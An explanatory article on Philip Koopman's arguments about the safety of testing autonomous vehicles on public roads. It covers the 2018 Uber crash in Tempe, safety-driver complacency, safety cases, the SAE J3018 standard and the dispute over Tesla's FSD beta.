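# Philip Koopman on the safety of public-road testing and safety drivers

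## The 2018 Tempe crash and what Koopman said went wrong

Philip Koopman, an engineer and faculty emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, has worked on autonomous-vehicle safety for almost 30 years and originated UL 4600, a safety standard for such vehicles, according to the Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo's 2026 speaker profile, *Philip Koopman*. He also co-founded Edge Case Research, which sells tools and services for testing autonomous vehicles and validating their safety, according to The Org's *Phil Koopman*. He therefore has a commercial interest in the kind of safety work he urges developers to do, and he has disclosed his industry work in his essays.

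An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software meant to do the whole driving task rather than assist a driver. Developers usually test these systems on public roads with a safety driver, a person in the vehicle whose job is to watch the system and take over when it errs. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car can steer and keep its distance, but a human must supervise it all the time. At Level 4, the system needs no human supervision within its stated operating conditions, such as particular streets or weather. A Level 4 prototype on test doesn't fit either description well, because its developers intend it to run without a supervisor but it still needs one.

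People who watch automation that usually works tend to lose attention and react more slowly, which researchers call automation complacency. To address this, Koopman wants developers to make a safety case for the test operation, including the driver. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### The crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling at 45 mph on its second lap of a fixed test route, and the automated driving system (ADS) had been driving for about 19 minutes. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by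 Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents.

Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The ADS classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, switched between the two several times, and settled on a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The software discarded the record of where she had been each time it changed her label, so it kept predicting that she would stay put or travel along the neighbouring lane. It did not register a collision course until 1.2 seconds before impact.

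Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so they programmed the ADS to hold back braking for one second after it detected an emergency, while the software checked the hazard or the driver took over. The driver got no alert when this pause began. After the pause, the ADS would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision without exceeding its braking limit of about 0.7 g. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, without braking fully to reduce the impact. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

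Uber had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, because Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with these features switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

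That left the safety driver as the main protection. Until autumn 2017, two people rode in each car, one watching the road and the other logging events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had simplified the logging and that having one person per car let it put more test vehicles on the road.

Investigators used footage from the inward-facing camera to work out that Vasquez spent 34 per cent of the car's moving time on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue one lap before the crash. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes, the final time from about 6 seconds to about 1 second before impact. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB estimated that an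 attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start a response that prevented the crash.

The agency determined that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures by Uber: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of safety drivers, and a lack of measures against complacency. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing the road while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

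The evidence on oversight is the most damaging to Uber. The company filmed its drivers, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported an infraction. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 safety drivers breaking the phone rule, and Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at recordings of Vasquez before the crash.

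Five days before Herzberg's death, an Uber manager named Miller warned executives by email that several backup drivers "appear to not have been properly vetted or trained", as Fortune (2018) reported. In the same email, quoted by Sherman (2018), Miller wrote that cars were damaged "nearly every other day" in February. Uber's records show only 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Miller may also have been counting minor damage and manual driving. The NTSB's findings did not support Miller's concern about training in Vasquez's case. She had completed a three-week course and 73 automated laps of the route, and the agency ruled out her experience and knowledge as factors.

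### Koopman's response in 2018

Long before these findings, Koopman (2018) wrote that "The real issue is why the safety driver didn't avoid the mishap". His article, *A Way Forward for Safe Self-Driving Car Road Testing*, appeared in the trade publication EE Times on 2 April 2018. The car was a prototype with unproven systems, and Uber had put a person in it so that its failures would do no harm. Koopman thought supporters and opponents of the technology were both arguing about the wrong thing. Supporters were comparing one death with the many that human drivers cause every day, while opponents called any avoidable death from immature technology unacceptable.

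What he asked of developers was modest. They did not have to prove that their autonomy worked, or reveal anything proprietary about it. They did have to explain why their testing was safe, and the presence of a safety driver was not enough of an explanation. He suggested three things to show:

- the safety driver always pays attention;
- the safety driver has time to react when something goes wrong;
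- the vehicle obeys when the safety driver does react.

He proposed a single human driver in an ordinary car as the safety standard. Two safety drivers might meet it if the company could show that pairs stay attentive for a whole session. Eye tracking might help, as might a display that outlines each pedestrian the system has detected, so that a driver watching the road can see when the system has missed one.

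The NTSB later established that the ADS disengaged as soon as Vasquez took the wheel, so the vehicle met the requirement to obey the safety driver. There was time to react, though not much, and the silent one-second pause wasted some of it. The operation failed to keep the driver attentive. Uber banned phone use and had a camera that could have exposed the violation, but it did not routinely use the camera to check whether the ban was working.

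Six days after the EE Times essay, Koopman made the same complaint about the UK Department for Transport's 2015 code of practice for testing, which he otherwise admired. The code called for companies to have robust procedures for keeping test drivers alert, but did not explicitly call for them to collect data showing that the procedures worked. He observed that a company that dismisses a sleepy driver only replaces them with another who will have as much trouble staying awake.

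Uber published a safety report on 2 November 2018, and Koopman reviewed it on his blog. He called it perhaps the most thorough set of safety documents from any developer so far, and he welcomed its attention to safety culture and to the training of safety drivers, whom Uber had renamed "mission specialists". He had doubts about the software process, which seemed to rely heavily on fixing bugs found in testing, but he thought most of them would matter when Uber removed the driver. He pressed for data on how often the specialists became distracted. Without it, he wrote, outsiders could not know whether the approach worked "until a crash is in the news". He also wanted periodic reports on Uber's promised reforms and an independent monitor inside the company, and the same from every other firm testing on public roads.

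Uber resumed testing that December with two specialists in each car and a top speed of 25 mph. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. These changes addressed driver attention but did not include publishing the figures Koopman had asked for.

### The explanations he rejected

Koopman returned to the crash in December 2019, after the NTSB had adopted its report. He praised the investigation, then went through eleven common interpretations of the crash and marked each one "not the point".

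Koopman responded to several claims about Herzberg, the pedestrian who was killed. To people who still believed she had jumped out of the dark, he replied that she had walked across almost four lanes in view of the car. In a police re-enactment under the same lighting, an officer at the wheel could see a stand-in for her from 637 feet. Koopman also argued that people jaywalk when the nearest junction is 125 yards away and a paved path crosses the median, even where signs prohibit it. On her apparent drug use, he said that children and distracted walkers are not fully alert either, and that the public has no duty to be ready to jump out of the way of a prototype vehicle.

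Koopman accepted that better tracking or working emergency brakes would have made the crash less likely, but he said avoiding pedestrians was the safety driver's job. Companies test to find defects, he argued, so banning imperfect systems would amount to banning road testing at that stage. He also said the crash did not prove that self-driving technology could never work, since everyone already knew it was immature.

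Koopman also argued that complacency is the expected result of asking a person to supervise automation that works most of the time. If a company fires one inattentive driver and changes nothing else, it should expect another driver to become inattentive too.

The remaining problem was safety culture, and Koopman endorsed the NTSB's call for a safety management system (SMS), an organisation's formal policies and routines for finding, reducing and monitoring risk. The NTSB divides an SMS into safety policy, risk management, assurance and promotion. Assurance means continually checking that existing protections work, which in Uber's case would have included watching the videos. Koopman told companies without an SMS to stop public-road testing until they had one, and to meet at least the details of Pennsylvania's testing guidelines. He regarded even that as only a first step towards a good safety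 culture.

His dismissal of the braking systems is harder to accept than the rest. He set them aside because they would not "entirely prevent" the next death, but no safety culture can guarantee that either. Volvo's simulation suggests that its standard equipment would probably have saved Herzberg, and the NTSB counted disabling it as an added risk in its own right. In his remarks on the British code, Koopman had written that a test vehicle should pose minimal danger to pedestrians even when the safety driver does nothing, and that the driver should handle surprises and not serve as the primary control. That is hard to reconcile with his 2019 treatment of the ADS's failures.

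Much of the argument holds if culture means whatever determines which protections a company keeps. Uber disabled Volvo's automatic braking, suppressed its own system's braking, and removed the second person from the car. Each decision had a technical or operational reason, but Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager to ask what protection was left after all three.

### The comparison with human drivers

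In one of the eleven readings, some commentators considered a few deaths in testing acceptable for the sake of progress, because human drivers killed about 100 people in the United States on the day Herzberg died. Koopman replied that the comparison must account for miles driven. American drivers, including drunk, distracted and speeding ones, kill roughly one pedestrian per 500 million miles. Test fleets had covered so little of that distance that their "budget" for deaths should still be zero.

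Uber's mileage makes the point concrete. Its cars passed 1 million autonomous miles in the first year of its Pittsburgh pilot, according to Transport Topics' *Uber's Self-Driving Fleet Logs More Than 1 Million Autonomous Miles*. A later announcement, apparently from early 2018, put the total above 2 million, according to the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Uber's AI Self-Driving Cars and Trucks Have Already Driven 2M+ Autonomous Miles*. At the ordinary rate:

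2 million ÷ 500 million = 0.004 expected pedestrian deaths

That is about one chance in 250. If the true total on the day of the crash was 3 million miles, the expected number rises only to 0.006.

The benchmark is somewhat unfair to Uber because it includes motorways, where few people walk, while Uber tested on ordinary streets in Tempe. If such streets are five times as deadly per mile, the expected number of deaths rises to 0.02, still far below one. Including other companies' mileage would also raise it, but 20 million miles across the industry would give only 0.04 expected deaths at the national rate. So the "price of progress" argument fails on the figures available. But one death is far too little data to measure how dangerous Uber's testing was, and the calculation cannot show whether culture, software or one driver's conduct was to blame.

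### The driver's responsibility

A Yavapai County prosecutor decided in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, as Wamsley reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the safety driver, with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, on the Arizona State Law Journal's website. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. Uber reached a settlement with Herzberg's family, so Green's complaint in *Death By Uber 1* that the company "escaped all liability" is true only of criminal liability.

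The prosecutors' view has serious support. Uber prohibited phone use at the wheel and treated it as grounds for dismissal. Sherman reported that police concluded Vasquez had been watching the talent show *The Voice* for 42 minutes before the crash. The law journal article raises the question of whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation, but Tempe did not require an instant response, because someone watching the road would have had those 2 to 4 seconds.

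It is less clear whether this was complacency or misconduct, and the NTSB described it as both. It called the 26.5-second look a clear example of deliberate distraction, and her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. In a separate statement, its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, asked why anyone would do such a thing and pointed to the 73 laps she had completed without disaster.

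The timing suggests that Vasquez's inattention was at least partly misconduct. She began streaming a television show at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply drift during a dull drive. But dozens of uneventful laps may have made watching a show at the wheel seem safe. Complacency can lead a driver to break a rule as well as to lose attention, and the record does not show what Vasquez would have done in a car she had to steer herself.

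Koopman's main demand, that companies demonstrate their safety drivers are attentive, applies whether a driver is streaming a show or has let her mind wander. A company would have to detect both, and the phone is probably easier to spot on camera. The driver's guilt does not excuse Uber's failure to check whether she was paying attention.

His prediction that a replacement driver would fail in the same way is easier to challenge. If Vasquez was an unusual offender, better selection and firmer discipline might have been enough. The 18 earlier phone violations suggest that she was not so unusual, but Uber kept no record of how many videos its managers had checked to find them, so the violation rate is unknown. Koopman had to look beyond Tempe for evidence that attentive, well-meaning people also supervise automation badly, and he turned to experiments in his 2019 paper on safety cases.

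## The 2019 safety case for road testing

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the prototype and the person watching it as a single system. They call that person the supervisor, and they argue that a credible safety case for road testing must include three claims:

1. The supervisor is alert and able to respond to an autonomy failure in time.
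2. The supervisor manages autonomy failures adequately.
3. The automation's failure profile is one that a human can supervise effectively.

An autonomy failure is an error that would be dangerous if nobody corrected it. The failure profile is how often the automation fails, in what ways and with how much warning.

Koopman's essays from the same period indicate what evidence he would accept. As he had said of the British code, a company needs data from its actual test drives to show that its safety drivers are alert. A limit on shift length means little unless the company checks that drivers keep to it, feel no pressure to skip breaks and are awake at the end of a shift. The company also has to check that the car leaves them enough time to react in practice, because distracted drivers react more slowly.

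An alert supervisor can still do the wrong thing, such as by swerving into the next lane. Evidence that a company manages this risk adequately would therefore include tests of how drivers respond to failures. The tests would be repeated over time because Koopman thought drivers' skills needed continual training. He also wanted companies to design the takeover mechanism to a functional safety standard, which sets engineering rules for preventing electronic faults from causing harm.

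The failure profile requires evidence about the automation itself. Koopman distrusted the number of disengagements, or times when the driver or the system ends automated driving, as evidence because a company that wants a low count gives its drivers a reason to hesitate before taking over. The count also leaves out failures that nobody noticed, so an inattentive driver can make the automation look better than it is. A company would have to search its recordings for those failures too.

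The paper sets out its argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard way of drawing a safety case as a tree. Rectangles hold goals, the claims the company must establish. Parallelograms hold strategies, which explain how a large goal breaks down into smaller ones. Each branch should end in a circle, called a solution, that points to evidence such as a test report or a month of camera records. Other shapes record assumptions and context, such as the streets and weather in which the claim holds.

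A diagram lets a reader pick any claim and trace what supports it. If the only evidence under "the supervisor is alert" is a written ban on phones, the reader can easily see the gap. However, GSN does not test the quality of the evidence, so a well-organized diagram can still rely on a poor study.

### Failure rate and miss rate

The central relation in the paper is a multiplication:

uncorrected failures per mile = autonomy failures per mile × probability that the supervisor fails to correct one

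Koopman and Osyk write that the total failure rate *includes* this product, so the total can also cover other dangers, such as a supervisor who grabs the wheel when the automation is right.

A supervisor can miss a failure by reacting too late, or by reacting in time but wrongly. As a made-up example, a supervisor who reacts too late to 3 per cent of failures and wrongly to 2 per cent of the rest would miss about 5 per cent overall.

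If the miss rate stayed fixed, every improvement in the automation would make testing safer. But because of automation complacency, the miss rate tends to rise as the failure rate falls. Koopman divided the development of an automated vehicle into five regions:

1. The automation fails often and dangerously, for example by trying to run off the road every few seconds. The supervisor should stop the test, and the car should not be on public roads at all.
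2. The automation fails fairly often but works, or errs harmlessly, most of the time. The supervisor expects trouble within seconds or minutes and is more likely to stay alert. The main risks are a badly executed response and eventual fatigue.
3. The automation fails infrequently. The supervisor may lose focus and respond late or wrongly, while failures are still common enough to be dangerous.
4. The automation fails very infrequently and detects most of its failures itself, so it can warn the supervisor. Even a fairly disengaged person may then be good enough. This is close to SAE Level 3, at which the car drives itself but calls on a human when it needs help.
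5. The automation essentially never fails. The supervisor is there in case that belief is wrong, and it is hard to know how well they would perform.

Koopman expected supervisors to become less reliable with each step in this list. The combined danger is greatest in the middle, where the automation fails too rarely to keep the supervisor alert but too often to be safe without supervision. He called this the valley of degraded supervision.

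The figures in this example are invented, but they show how the valley could arise:

| Stage | Autonomy failures | Share the supervisor misses | Uncorrected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early prototype | 1 per 100 miles | 1 in 10,000 | 1 per 1 million miles |
| Improved prototype | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 in 20 | 1 per 200,000 miles |
| Nearly finished system | 1 per 1 million miles | 1 in 2 | 1 per 2 million miles |

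The improved prototype fails 100 times less often than the early one, but its supervisor is 500 times more likely to miss a failure, so the risk is five times higher. The nearly finished system fails 100 times less often than the improved prototype, and its supervisor is only ten times more likely to miss a failure, so its risk is a tenth as high.

Risk rises whenever the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. To keep the improved prototype as safe as the early one, the company would have to reduce the miss rate from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100.

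Koopman thought companies should supervise more rigorously as the automation moves from moderately frequent to infrequent failures, and revisit the safety case throughout. He called a manager's natural intuition to relax supervision as the car gets better dangerously wrong. The need for rigorous supervision eases only when the automation alone is about as safe as a human driver.

### How the argument changed after 2018

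A year earlier, in *A Way Forward for Safe Self-Driving Car Road Testing*, Koopman had required an attentive driver, enough time for the driver to react and a car that responds to the driver's commands. He wrote that "whether the autonomy fails doesn't enter into it", except that the automation has to give up control when the driver takes over.

The 2019 version of the safety case has a separate claim about the software's failure profile. It no longer has a separate claim that the car obeys its supervisor, although a supervisor can hardly manage a failure in a car that ignores the brake pedal. The revised argument is stricter because it also requires a company to show that its software fails in ways its drivers can handle, whereas the 2018 version let the company concentrate on its drivers and say little about its software.

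In December 2019, Koopman seemed to return to his earlier position. Writing about the Tempe crash, he said that the safety of testing was about the safety driver, whichever functions of the prototype were active. His own formula, however, implies that those functions matter too. If an emergency brake halves the number of dangerous failures and the driver behaves as before, the risk also halves. If the driver comes to rely on the brake, the miss rate may rise and cancel the gain.

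In the December statement, Koopman may have meant only that a company should not count on unproven software to rescue an inattentive driver, which would fit the 2019 paper. But as a general account of testing safety, the statement leaves out the claim about the failure profile, so the paper is the better guide to his argument.

Koopman returns in later writing to how the automation fails. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, he imagines a car that stops at only half of all stop signs, so its supervisor will be ready to brake at every one. If the car has instead stopped at 999 in a row, he finds it hard to believe that anyone will be ready when it runs the thousandth.

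People also learn about each function separately. A supervisor may watch closely at exit ramps, where the lane keeping struggles, but no longer think about traffic lights because the car has handled them a hundred times. The same car can therefore be in the valley for one task and well short of it for another, and an average failure rate would not show this.

Koopman also distinguishes limitations from misbehaviours. A limitation is a predictable boundary that the supervisor understands, such as a system not being designed to detect traffic lights. A sudden swerve is a misbehaviour, and if it is severe enough, even a professional driver cannot correct it. Two prototypes with the same failure rate could therefore have very different miss rates.

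### What experiments have found

Koopman drew his curves from hypothetical data. The curve for a less supervisable system dips below the safety of an ordinary human driver, while the curve for a more supervisable system stays above it. Determining which curve describes a real test fleet requires empirical data.

Fu, Johns and colleagues (2020) ran the experiment closest to his argument, reported in *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* They had 48 people drive through a simulated suburb in cars with automatic emergency braking. The braking missed hazards, worked perfectly or gave false alarms, and participants later faced a potentially fatal failure. Drivers whose braking systems were less sensitive, and so missed more hazards, were more vigilant and handled the failure better. Higher levels of automation made drivers perform worse, whether the braking missed hazards or gave false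 alarms. Green adds in *Death By Uber 3* that most of the supervised cars hit the pedestrian after a run of perfect performance.

This is good evidence that people relax when automation seems reliable. It does not show that the overall risk rises, because failures also become rarer and the miss rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. If the supervisor of the early prototype in the table missed 1 failure in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, that prototype would have one uncorrected failure per 10,000 miles. The improved prototype fails only once in 10,000 miles, so it could not be worse even if its supervisor missed every failure.

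Risk rises as steeply as it does in the table only if supervisors are extremely good at the start, and a study of 48 people cannot establish a miss rate as low as 1 in 10,000. Koopman's practical advice does not depend on such a rise. Even if risk is gradually falling, testing can be more dangerous than ordinary driving throughout the middle stage, and relaxing supervision then would increase the danger.

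Other experiments measured how quickly people respond. Green describes a 2009 simulator study by Merat and Jamson in which a vehicle moved into the car's lane from the left. People driving manually responded in about 0.9 seconds, while people supervising automation took about 2.4 seconds. At 45 mph, the speed of the Uber car in Tempe, a car travels about 30 metres in the extra 1.5 seconds. In another simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later when supervising than when driving manually, and had less time left before a collision.

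Keeping a driver's eyes on the road may not solve the problem. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) describe three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Some drivers who were looking at the obstacle with their hands on the wheel still wrongly expected the automation to handle it.

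A camera could have recorded those drivers as attentive. In Koopman's safety case, evidence of where a supervisor is looking would therefore support the claim about alertness without showing that the supervisor will act. Victor and colleagues concluded that designers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver must actively lead.

There is less evidence about people in the safety driver's role. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which seven participants acted as safety drivers on a route through Sydney. The researchers used an infrared camera to track which way each participant's head was turned, and compared this with the positions of pedestrians and vehicles detected by the car's sensors. They concentrated on a busy T-junction,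 where a driver has to look both ways. Their software rated attention as low on 10 of the 25 laps, and they observed that attention declined as participants got used to the technology.

Koopman would predict the decline, but the figure of 10 in 25 is weaker evidence than it looks. The software sorted the laps into two groups by comparing them with one another, so "low" means lower than on the other laps, not necessarily unsafe. Head position is also only a rough guide to where someone is looking, and the researchers did not measure how many automation failures the participants missed.

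None of these experiments gives a miss rate for professional test drivers. Green argues that real supervisors will do worse than laboratory subjects, who know they are being tested and take part only briefly. He cites work by the engineer Missy Cummings in which the average driver on a dull simulated road began to lose attention after 20 minutes, and some after eight. A safety driver may spend months at the job. But companies can select and train their drivers and watch them on camera, which should help. It is unclear which effect is larger.

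### Templeton's defence of safety drivers

Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, had defended the use of safety drivers by mid-May 2018, almost a year before the paper appeared. In *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, he accepts that road testing puts the public at risk and asks whether society should tolerate that risk.

Templeton's main comparison is with driving instructors. Society lets unskilled teenagers drive on public roads with an adult beside them, who may have a second brake pedal, because practice in a car park soon stops being useful. Each lesson from a prototype can also improve the whole fleet rather than a single driver. He concedes that the companies, unlike teenagers, have billions of dollars and can afford safer ways to develop the cars, if any exist.

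Koopman wants companies to measure how often safety drivers miss a dangerous event, whether that is one time in 100 or one in 100,000, and to combine this with how often the car needs help. If the car and safety driver together are as safe as an ordinary driver, testing puts the public at no more risk than pizza delivery does. He estimates that ordinary drivers have roughly one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. If every uncorrected failure in the invented table led to such a crash, the improved prototype would crash two and a half times as often as an ordinary driver, and the other two would crash less often.

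Templeton and Koopman agree on a good deal. Both judge the car and driver together and use an ordinary human driver as the benchmark. Templeton even suggests there may be a "valley of danger" in which a system is good enough to cause complacency but still needs supervision. He favours two-person crews and monitoring of the driver's gaze to manage this risk.

The comparison with instructors works best for an immature prototype. A learner makes frequent mistakes, so the instructor has good reason to stay alert, and lessons end once the learner is competent. A safety driver must keep watching even after the car is competent at most things. Templeton recognises this and calls safety driving the harder job because it takes so long.

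Templeton and Koopman disagree about whether very poor systems should be tested on public roads. Templeton cites cruise control to argue that no system is too poor to use with a safety driver, because people cope well with a machine that needs constant help. Koopman would not allow a car on public streets if it repeatedly tries to leave the road. His distinction between limitations and misbehaviours explains why cruise control is a weak precedent. Cruise control never steers, which is a limitation the driver always knows about, whereas a crude prototype may misbehave in ways nobody expects.

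Templeton also assumes that the errors of the car and the driver are reasonably independent, or that drivers become more careful in complex situations, where the car is most likely to fail. But some situations are difficult for both. Suppose supervisors miss 1 in 1,000 easy failures and 1 in 10 hard ones, and a tenth of all failures are hard. They would miss about 1 failure in 92 overall. A company that tested its drivers only on easy failures would underestimate the danger by a factor of 11. The claim about the failure profile therefore has to cover the kinds of failure as well as their number.

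The car's figures have the same problem. Templeton cites a report that Uber's cars needed help about once every 13 miles, which ought to have been often enough to keep a supervisor alert. But Vasquez had already travelled the same route more than 70 times, so her expectations would have depended on how the car behaved there rather than on the fleet average.

Measured miss rates would settle much of the dispute, but they are hardest to obtain in the valley, where they matter most. At one failure per 10,000 miles, a company would see about 100 failures in a million miles. If its supervisors missed five of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true miss rate would run from about 1.6 to 11 per cent, and the company would have exposed the public to five uncorrected failures to get that estimate. It could stage failures on a test track instead, but supervisors who suspect a failure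 is coming will probably be more alert than on an ordinary shift.

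## Testing standards and Tesla owners as test drivers, 2019 to 2024

No authority demanded measured miss rates after the Tempe crash. The NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* notes that the United States has no federal requirement that companies manage the safety risks of testing automated vehicles on public roads. Pennsylvania published guidelines for testers in 2018, and in 2019 Koopman treated them as a minimum when he wrote about the crash. Meanwhile, the industry wrote standards for safety drivers.

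### What the industry asks of safety drivers

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published a best practice for test drivers in November 2019. AVSC (2019) covers how to select drivers, train them in ordinary driving and then on the automated system, introduce them to public roads, and re-evaluate them periodically. It suggests at least three years of driving experience, according to FenderBender's *Safety Group Notes Need for Human Oversight with AVs* (2019).

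SAE International first issued J3018, its document on road testing, in 2015. The first version largely ignored the backup driver, according to Gardner Web's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*. The September 2019 revision recommended training in the classroom, in simulators, on closed tracks and on public roads. It also recommended regular breaks and two people in each car, so one could watch the road while the other entered data. Drivers of early prototypes, which need frequent intervention, were to learn emergency handling and evasive driving.

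In December 2020 SAE added the consortium's material and raised J3018 from an Information Report to a Recommended Practice. SAE International (2020) recommends that companies pair novices with experienced testers, report unexpected behaviour consistently and tell drivers about updates that affect the car's performance. Engineers may retune the software during a test only after a qualified person has judged the risk acceptable. According to Koopman's *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024), the standard also covers workload, route selection, pre-trip checks, driver monitoring, debriefing and incident response.

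J3018 excludes Level 2 features, which rely on a human supervisor even when finished. It also excludes remote test driving because, according to SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020), too little was known about it "to provide even preliminary guidance". It does not address collecting and keeping data on how vehicles and test drivers perform, evidence Koopman had been asking for since 2018, so a company could follow J3018 and still not know how often its drivers miss a failure.

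The December 2020 edition was still current in mid-2026. In July 2026 SAE International issued a separate procedure, *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026), under which drivers can take an examination and earn an endorsement. This may help companies hire, but an examination measures a driver's skill on the day of the test, and lack of skill was not the problem in the Tempe crash.

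### Koopman's case for requiring J3018

New York City made conformance to J3018 a condition of testing in September 2021. Koopman welcomed the rule in *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Guidance for State & City DOTs* (2021), an essay for departments of transportation (DOTs). He argued that J3018 deals with the safety driver and places no constraints on the automation being tested. A company can therefore comply without revealing trade secrets, and a city does not have to write its own rules for qualifying drivers.

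About half a dozen developers and their advocates had told a city hearing that the proposed rules would turn New York into a backwater for innovation. Koopman called the claim that reporting safety data would give away trade secrets "utter nonsense". He has some stake in the standards he recommends, since he sits on voting committees for them. But the industry wrote J3018 itself, so it is awkward for developers to call it unworkable.

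Koopman regarded conformance to J3018 as a starting point. He thought the standard seemed to assume that a trained driver would be an effective one, so he wanted cities to ask for regular figures as well, such as how often the driver monitor raises an alert and how often drivers intervene wrongly without crashing. He also proposed a target that testing be at least as safe as unimpaired human driving on local roads in the same conditions. New York required a safety plan and a declaration that testing would be safer than a human driver, but no proof of the declaration.

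Koopman writes in the essay that testing safety "is not about the automation technology", which again leaves out the 2019 paper's claim about the failure profile. But in the same essay he wants companies to test every software update on a closed course and switch off any feature that fails there, which would at least keep known defects off public roads.

In 2022 he wrote that companies were mostly not conforming to J3018, though he gave no count. In December 2021 the AVSC announced that an outside certification body, TÜV SÜD, had audited Argo AI's procedures for selecting, training and overseeing test drivers.

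### Tesla's beta testers

J3018 assumes that a company chooses and trains its test drivers. In October 2020 Tesla began releasing a beta version of its "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) software to customers, who supervised it in their own cars. Tesla warned them that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and told them to keep their hands on the wheel. By September 2021 about 2,000 customers were reportedly testing it, and Tesla was preparing to let more owners apply.

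That month Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, argued in *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?*, published in JURIST, that Tesla was breaking California's rules. They relied on J3016, the SAE document that defines the levels of automation. Under it, a feature's level depends on what the manufacturer intends the production version to do, and a Level 4 design does not become Level 2 because a test driver is supervising it. Tesla described FSD as designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Koopman and Widen concluded that it was a Level 4 prototype, or Level 3 if owners would have to take over when the system failed. California regulates vehicles at both levels as autonomous.

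Tesla had a state permit to test autonomous vehicles with a driver, but only its employees, contractors or "designees" could do the testing. Under the regulations, a designee operates the manufacturer's vehicles. Widen and Koopman argued that because FSD owners were driving their own cars, the programme was a deployment rather than testing. Deployment required a different permit, for which Tesla had apparently not applied. They also considered the owners' lack of training dangerous, but their legal objection did not depend on it.

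Tesla answered that FSD needs a fully attentive driver and is therefore a Level 2 driver-assistance feature. Widen and Koopman found its letters to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) evasive. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "continues to firmly root the vehicle in SAE Level 2 capability", which they took to mean only that Tesla's path to Level 4 started at Level 2. That reading is strained. Another letter is a bigger problem for their argument, because in it Tesla described the final public release as Level 2. If the level depends on what the manufacturer intends for the production feature, that description is a statement of intent, and it contradicts what Tesla was telling customers. A regulator applying this test would have to decide which statement to believe.

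Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, reached a similar conclusion through different reasoning. In *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*, he distinguishes a system's functional level, what its developer assumes it can do now, from its aspirational level, what the developer hopes it will eventually do. He agreed with Tesla that FSD functioned as driver assistance, but argued that Tesla had shown a larger aim by choosing that name and was using selected customers to pursue it. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said a public beta was necessary because internal staff could not test every hardware configuration in all conditions.

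California's law covers technology with the "capability" to drive without human control or monitoring. Smith argued that a prototype can have this capability before it can drive safely, which is why it needs a human driver. If the law excluded cars that need a supervisor, the state's rules for testing with a driver would not apply to any car.

This argument is stronger in California because, as Smith notes, the state's regulations cited an older edition of J3016 that lacked the sentence about test drivers on which Widen and Koopman relied. Smith treats the customers as people Tesla had designated to test, so Tesla had to follow the testing rules, whereas Widen and Koopman say the customers could not be designees, so Tesla needed a deployment permit. On either view, the DMV had authority over the programme.

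In January 2022, the California DMV told Tesla that it was reconsidering how it regulated the company's public self-driving test. It cited recent software updates, videos of dangerous use, federal investigations and the opinions of other experts, according to *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla's Public Self-Driving Test* (Shekhawat and Kalia, 2022). If the DMV classed the cars as autonomous, Tesla would have to report every crash on public roads, even when a person was driving manually, and the state would publish the reports along with data on disengagements.

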